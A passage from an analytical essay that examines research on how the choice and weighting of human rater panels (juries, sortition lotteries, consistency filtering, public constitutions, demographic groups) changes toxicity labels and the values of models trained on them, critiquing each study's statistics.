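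Moderators of online communities then designed juries for the paper, which analysed 16 of them. The moderators gave non-white people 2.9 times their share in the original data, where 74% of raters were white. On average, 13.6% of decisions switched between toxic and non-toxic, which the abstract rounds to 14%.

That figure overstates the effect of the seats alone. Gordon and colleagues compared their juries with a standard classifier, so the method changed along with the make-up of the jury. Their model also predicted the average rating of the people who had judged a comment more accurately than the classifier did, with a typical error of 0.27 points compared with 0.41. Some decisions would probably have changed even if the juries had matched the original raters exactly. Running the jury model once with the old proportions and once with the new ones would have isolated the effect of the seats.

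As one would expect, raters disagreed more about the comments whose label changed. Two random raters disagreed about these comments 46% of the time, and about the rest 37% of the time. Individual differences mattered more than group membership, as Orlikowski and colleagues also found. The standard classifier predicted a person's ratings with an error of 0.90. Knowing the rater's groups reduced the error to 0.81, and knowing the individual as well reduced it to 0.61.

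### Dropping inconsistent raters

A developer can change the result without changing any demographic quota by deciding whose answers are reliable enough to count. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, found that people often contradict themselves. One PRISM participant rated the same reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. Among 683 pairs of nearly identical exchanges, each pair rated by a single participant, about 20% had ratings that differed by at least 15 points. A gap of a few points between two small groups means little when one person's ratings vary this much.

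The researchers then analyzed *PluriHarms* (2026), a dataset in which 100 people in the United States rated how harmful it would be to answer various requests, from 0 to 100. They grouped the requests by theme, such as privacy or self-harm, and measured how much each rater's scores varied within a theme compared with random sets of that rater's scores. The more consistent half of the raters gave scores about 13 points higher on average, so removing inconsistent raters makes the panel stricter. A gap that large between two groups of roughly 50 people is very unlikely to be due to chance.

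Ghafouri and colleagues report that filtering out the inconsistent raters reversed the majority label, harmful or not harmful, for 18.6% of requests. Based on their appendix, the correct figure may be about 11%. In simulated panels of five, 17 of the dataset's 150 labels changed when only the consistent half of raters could serve, and 11 changed when only the inconsistent half could. Ghafouri and colleagues may have added the two results together, which gives 28 labels, or 18.7%.

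Panels of five are also noisy, whoever serves on them. If 60% of raters consider a request harmful, two random panels of five will disagree about it 43% of the time. The researchers drew many panels, which removes much of this noise, but they don't report how many labels would have changed if they had discarded a random half of the raters. Without that comparison, it is unclear how many reversals came from inconsistency and how many from requests that were nearly tied.

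The measure of consistency may be unfair to careful raters. A theme can contain both mild and dangerous requests, and a rater who distinguishes between them will have more varied scores than one who calls everything harmful. It would be safer to show raters the same request twice, some time apart, and exclude only those whose two answers differ greatly.

Age, ethnicity, education and politics hardly predicted who was inconsistent, although a sample of about 100 people could miss small effects. Dropping the inconsistent raters would therefore barely change the panel's demographic profile. Two panels could match the same census equally well and still label requests differently because only one developer filtered its raters.

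## Do models trained on different panels behave differently?

Dropping raters or changing a jury can reverse the label on a text, but a model trained on the new labels may still answer much as before, because its answers also depend on its earlier training data, how the developer trained it, and chance. To isolate the effect of a panel, researchers have to train several models on different people's judgments and compare them. The few who have tried found measurable differences, most of them only a few percentage points. The largest probably has little to do with how representative the panel was.

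### One pool of raters, four training sets

The most complete test is the sortition experiment by Sana and colleagues. They turned participants' scores from the PRISM conversations into 57,750 pairs of answers, treating one answer as preferred even if it scored only one point higher. They then used DPO to train Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters on four sets of pairs.

The full pool contains every pair from 1,394 raters, and each pair counts equally. The reweighted pool contains the same pairs but weights each rater by their chance of being selected in a lottery with US demographic quotas. The drawn panel contains only the pairs from the 145 people that lottery selected, the largest panel the quotas allowed. The US sample contains the pairs from 230 people in PRISM's census-matched US sample.

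OpenAI's GPT-5.2 wrote 40 questions about each of the 75 principles in the public constitution from Anthropic's 2023 project. The four trained models and the untrained starting model answered all 3,000 questions. GPT-5.2 then ranked the five answers to each question five times, with the answers presented in a different order each time. A model's score is the average number of other models it beat, from 0 to 4.

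| Training data | Raters | Pairs | Passes through the data | Score, 1 billion | Score, 3 billion | Score, 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drawn panel | 145 | 5,737 | about 20 | 2.33 | 2.39 | 2.46 |
| US sample | 230 | 9,541 | about 12 | 2.17 | 2.15 | 2.12 |
| Reweighted pool | 1,394 | 57,750 | 2 | 1.88 | 1.88 | 2.01 |
| Full pool | 1,394 | 57,750 | 2 | 1.84 | 1.84 | 1.93 |
| None | – | – | – | 1.78 | 1.74 | 1.49 |

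At 8 billion parameters, the drawn panel's model beat the full pool's model in 61.8% of comparisons and the US sample's model in 57.6%. The reweighted pool's model beat the full pool's model in 52.0%, with a 95% confidence interval from 50.6% to 53.4%. Sana and colleagues used six methods to turn the rankings into an overall order, and all six gave the same order. But the methods all use the same rankings by the same judge, so they aren't six independent tests.

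The researchers also report that the advantage of using a panel grows with model size. The reweighted pool's lead over the full pool doubled from 0.04 to 0.08, but the drawn panel's lead over the full pool shows no steady trend, at 0.49, 0.56 and 0.53.

### Does representativeness explain the gain?

A proof by Sana and colleagues gives a reason to doubt their view that these results support representative panels. It shows that reweighting has the same training objective as the lottery's panels have on average, so both methods aim at the same demographic profile. If that profile explained the lottery's gain, reweighting should have produced most of it. Reweighting produced about a sixth, 2.0 percentage points above an even split compared with the lottery's 11.8.

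The proof doesn't settle the matter, because it concerns a given model's training error, not how well the finished models rank. Sana and colleagues also rescaled the weights within each small batch of pairs, so the match is only approximate in practice. Still, something other than the panel's average make-up must account for most of the difference between 52.0% and 61.8%.

Even the 2.0 points may not be due purely to demographics. Reweighting also gave each rater equal influence before applying the lottery weights, whereas in the full pool, raters who made more comparisons had more influence. Training on the full pool with each rater weighted equally would have separated this effect from that of the lottery weights.

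Repeated use of the smaller datasets may explain the rest. Every model trained for 3,538 steps, so the researchers had to reuse pairs from the smaller sets, and the final ranking follows the number of passes through the data. The models started with no training in conversation. Repeated training on the same few thousand pairs may have taught them more firmly to answer a question directly and then stop, which a judge would reward under almost any principle.

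Sana and colleagues checked part of this explanation. Training had changed the parameters of the two models trained on small sets by 0.28% and 0.29% of their overall size, compared with 0.24% for the others. The researchers retrained both for fewer steps, until the changes were about equal. The order stayed the same, and the drawn panel's lead over the full pool shrank only from 0.53 to 0.50. That lead is therefore not explained only by its model having changed more. But the shorter training still went through its pairs about 12 times, so the check doesn't show whether repetition had an effect.

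Luck could also explain the difference. The lottery could have produced many different panels, and the researchers trained on only one. If 55% of the pool prefers an answer, a random panel of 145 will have a majority against it about one time in ten. Luck could just as easily have made the drawn panel worse. The results at three model sizes are less reassuring than they look, because all three appear to have used the same 145 people. The confidence intervals reflect variation between questions, not between panels or training runs.

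Where the panel's members lived also counts against the idea that it won by representing Americans. Only 56 of its 145 members took part from the United States, and 27 from the United Kingdom. Yet the panel beat the US sample, whose members all lived in the United States, on a test based on a constitution by US adults. Sana and colleagues suggest that the LEXIMIN lottery may have helped by protecting people with rare combinations of traits and by treating similar people alike. Those properties concern people's chances of selection before a draw, so they can't do much for the one panel that was used.

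The test may also be poor at detecting whose values a model has learned. GPT-5.2 wrote the questions and judged the answers, with no human check. Its five rankings of the same answers agreed well, so it was consistent, but the public might still disagree with it. The longer answer won only 53.7% of the time, so length had little influence. A bigger problem is that the constitution includes only statements with broad support in both opinion groups, so the test leaves out most of the subjects on which a different panel would want a different answer.

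A fairer comparison would draw perhaps 20 panels with quotas and 20 random panels of 145 without quotas, and train a model on each for the same number of passes. Sana and colleagues report no random panels. Until someone runs this comparison, I would treat the 52.0% as weak evidence for a small benefit from reweighting and the 61.8% as mostly unexplained.

The version of the paper for ICML 2026, a machine learning conference, is more cautious. Its title, *Pluralistic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, replaces "democratic" with "pluralistic". This version adds tests of other panel sizes, other ways of turning selection chances into weights, and a second dataset, and describes the correction as "useful but dataset-dependent". The drawn panel still did best on PRISM, but reweighting was more competitive where using only the drawn panel would have discarded much of the better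 data.

### A model trained on the public's constitution

Anthropic's 2023 project changed the written principles but not the raters. Huang and colleagues trained one model on the constitution that about 1,000 US adults had helped write and another on the constitution Anthropic used for Claude. Both models had the same earlier training text, human helpfulness ratings, number of training steps and random seed. This makes the comparison cleaner than the sortition experiment, although it compares a public panel with a company rather than two panels.

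The two constitutions shared roughly half of their concepts, by the researchers' own count. The public's version put more weight on objectivity and on accessibility for people with disabilities. More than half of its principles encouraged good behaviour, while Anthropic's focused on avoiding bad behaviour.

The project's design probably raised the overlap somewhat. Researchers started the discussion with 21 example statements, seven of them based on Anthropic's constitution. They also chose the cut-off for support so that both constitutions contained 95 distinct ideas. And they removed some suggestions, such as having the AI report illegal activity, that they considered impossible to carry out through a constitution.

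Screening people for familiarity with generative AI also narrowed who could take part. Huang and colleagues assumed that this would not bias the sample much, citing a March 2023 survey in which 58% of Americans had heard of ChatGPT. But by that figure, the screening could have excluded about two fifths of adults, probably including many who were older or less interested in technology.

The trained models had almost identical abilities.

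| Test | Public constitution | Anthropic's constitution |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 72.3% | 72.4% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 85.6% | 85.2% |
| Helpfulness, Elo points | 6 ± 9 | 8 ± 9 |
| Harmlessness, Elo points | 0 ± 9 | 22 ± 9 |

A gap of 22 Elo points means that raters would prefer the model trained on Anthropic's constitution to the other model about 53% of the time. Huang and colleagues describe this difference as only just statistically significant.

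The clearest change was in social bias. The researchers tested the models with questions that didn't give enough information to answer them, such as which of two people, one old and one young, struggles with technology. A biased model picks the person who fits the stereotype. The public model was less biased on all nine dimensions tested, including age, religion and nationality. The drop was comparatively large for disability, which matches the public's principle on accessibility. But Anthropic trained only one model per constitution, so nobody knows how much the scores would vary if it trained the same model again with a different seed.

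The public model also explained the evidence when someone asked whether the moon landing was faked, while the other model refused to answer. The researchers chose such questions to bring out differences between the constitutions, so these examples don't show how often ordinary users would notice a difference.

In a survey test, the public model's answers to political questions were two to three percentage points less similar to Americans' answers than the other model's were, across every group from very conservative to very liberal. Huang and colleagues think the public model declined to give an opinion more often because its constitution stressed impartiality. People who want an impartial chatbot don't want it to repeat their own opinions, so a model can follow a panel's wishes and still score worse on a test of how closely its answers match the panel's.

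A different thousand Americans might have produced much the same constitution, since the shares of voters who agreed and disagreed were about 75 percentage points apart on the median statement. The experiment shows that changing the principles can change a model and that the public's principles differed from the company's, but it can't show how the model would have changed if, for example, half the seats had gone to Indians.

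### Training on one group at a time

Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, came closer to comparing panels directly. They recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany, who each rated five chatbot answers on gender-related topics for toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity, stereotyping and helpfulness. All participants rated answers from the same set of 1,761, so differences in topic can't explain the results, though they might in PRISM.

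Men rated answers as 18% less toxic than women did, and Black participants rated them as 44% more emotionally aware than white participants did. These percentages come from a statistical model for ordered ratings and probably describe odds. If so, when a woman had a 50% chance of rating an answer above a certain level of toxicity, a man would have about a 45% chance.

The researchers then trained separate models on ratings from women and men, liberals and conservatives, and white and Black participants, with equal numbers of ratings from the two groups in each pair. They repeated this with seven starting models of 1 to 14 billion parameters and averaged the effects. They also varied how they collected and combined ratings.

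| Training choice | What they measured | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Liberals instead of conservatives | Emotional awareness | +4.9 |
| White instead of Black participants | Emotional awareness | +4.6 |
| Women instead of men | Toxicity | −3.5 |
| Five-point scale instead of two options | Toxicity | −4.4 |
| Every rating kept instead of a majority vote | Toxicity | −8.4 |

Replacing all the men with women reduced toxicity by 3.5 points, but this is a far larger change than any realistic quota would make. If the effect is roughly proportional, raising the share of women from 40% to 50% would lower toxicity by about a third of a point. Keeping every rating instead of taking a majority vote had more than twice the effect of replacing every man.

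Part of that advantage could come from having more data, because a majority vote reduces about three ratings per answer to one. But averaging also leaves one rating per answer, and it worked nearly as well as keeping them all. Using one rating picked at random did much worse. Ratings outside the majority therefore seem to have contained useful information. A developer who recruits a diverse panel and then takes a majority vote on each answer may lose much of what the diversity was meant to add.

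GPT-4o-mini, another OpenAI model, scored the finished models, and its scores agreed with human experts 85% of the time. "More emotionally aware" therefore means by the standards of GPT-4o-mini and those experts. Black participants might prefer the answers of the model trained on their own ratings, but the experiment didn't test this.

The study also didn't compare models trained on two random groups of participants, which would have shown how large a difference arises by chance. The effects were consistent over seven starting models, but all seven learned from the same people. Members of each group also disagreed a lot among themselves. Their agreement on toxicity was between 0.33 and 0.44, where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Nobody appears to have repeated the experiment with new participants.

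### Does pretraining settle the matter first?

Models learn from enormous amounts of text, in a stage called pretraining, before they are trained on any panel's judgments. If that text favours some groups' views, a few thousand comparisons from a panel may do little to correct the imbalance.

In *The Ghost Annotator*, Lai, Urbinati and colleagues (2026) make this argument about content moderation. They had four Llama and Qwen models label posts for hate speech, violence and similar problems, and looked for cases where a model chose a label that no human rater had chosen. They used the model's uncertainty in these cases to build a profile of it, which they call the ghost annotator, and compared this with similar profiles of human raters from around the world.

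If group membership made no difference, about 25% of every group would fall in the quarter of raters closest to the model. When Lai and colleagues built the model's profile from one of three other datasets, the figure was about 21% to 22% for men aged 18 to 30 from sub-Saharan Africa and nearly 29% for women aged 30 to 50 from Oceania. The results were almost the same for all four models. The young African men were the largest group, with 169 raters, so a shortage of them in the data can't explain the gap. Lai and colleagues suggest that the gap comes from pretraining text and that recruiting more diverse raters is therefore unlikely to fix it.

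The evidence for this is thin. With 169 people, chance alone would typically move the share by about three percentage points, and the lowest of ten groups will usually be more than three points below 25%. When the researchers built the model's profile from the same dataset as the human profiles, the share for young African men ranged from 13% to 27%, depending on the model. The near-identical results elsewhere could reflect the method, which reduces each rater and each model to three numbers. All four models had been instruction-trained, so the comparison can't separate the effects of pretraining from those of later stages. Lai and colleagues trained no models, so they didn't test whether a different panel would have helped.

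Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, offer much better evidence for a related claim. They had reward models score every word in their vocabulary as an answer to questions such as what the greatest thing ever is. Two of the models came from the same developer and were trained on the same human preferences, but the one built on Google's Gemma scored versions of "Love" highest, while the one built on Meta's Llama scored "Freedom" highest.

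The pattern held for ten leading reward models and 54 versions of the question. Models built on Gemma favoured words about relationships, and those built on Llama favoured words about individual achievement more than the Gemma-based models did. The original pretrained models showed the same difference in their word probabilities, before any rater was involved.

In one experiment, reward models built on Llama and Gemma were trained on identical preferences. The gap between them was widest at the start and narrowed during training, but with about 77,000 preference pairs it stopped narrowing a third of the way through. It took roughly 100,000 pairs or more to largely remove the gap, and even that did not close the gap with Qwen, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba.

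By that standard, the 5,737 pairs from the drawn panel are very few. Training on them 20 times repeats the same opinions without adding new ones. Meta's Community Alignment dataset is about 40 times as large and has a better chance. The threshold is only a rough guide because it comes from one-word answers, two kinds of values and fairly small models.

The starting model also matters because the usual penalty for moving away from it limits how common initially rare answers can become during preference training. Pretraining may therefore weaken a panel's influence on both the reward model and the model trained with it.

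### Contrasting answers give a panel more power

After pretraining, developers usually train a model on example answers, a step called supervised fine-tuning, before training it on raters' preferences. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) followed Llama and Qwen models through this step and the preference training that followed. They repeatedly asked the models 550 questions based on PRISM, on subjects such as immigration and abortion, and recorded whether the answers supported a position, opposed it or stayed neutral.

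In one Llama model, training on example answers from real conversations with an older version of ChatGPT raised the share of neutral answers on immigration by 38 percentage points, mostly within the first tenth of training. A different set of examples barely changed neutrality but raised support for immigration by 15 points. Whoever writes the example answers may therefore have more influence than the people who later compare answers, even if a developer advertises only the second group as its panel.

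Preference training usually changed the models' positions less. Under DPO, no position on abortion, immigration or climate change moved by more than 13 points. Bhatia and colleagues describe the changes overall as minimal, although another method raised support for action on climate change by 27 points. They attribute the weak effect to the preference pairs, in which the chosen and rejected answers mostly took similar positions.

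When researchers built pairs of answers that clearly disagreed, preference training changed the models' values, and the result depended on the training method. This fits what Zhang and colleagues found about offering people a narrow range of answers. Pretraining therefore limits a panel's influence most when the panel sees few comparisons or the answers it compares are similar. Developers can change both the number of comparisons and how much the answers differ.

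### Equal-state and population weights remain untested

Nobody appears to have published an experiment that trains one model with every country weighted equally and another with countries weighted by population. Ali and colleagues had participants in the United States and Germany but didn't train a separate model on each group. The population-proportional method by Kim and colleagues comes closest, but it takes the pool of raters as given and doesn't determine how many should come from each country.

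Community Alignment would allow a first test, because India's weight would differ so much between the equal-states and population rules. Both models could train on the same comparisons for the same number of passes, with only the weights changed, which avoids the main problem with the sortition experiment. A third set of models, trained with the population weights shuffled at random among raters, would show how much difference arises by chance.

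I expect the choice of panel to have a small effect on how models answer everyday requests, since preferences on these seem to differ little between countries. Alcohol, abortion and homosexuality are better topics for testing this because the choice of weights matters more there, but the raters would first need to be shown answers that really disagree with each other.
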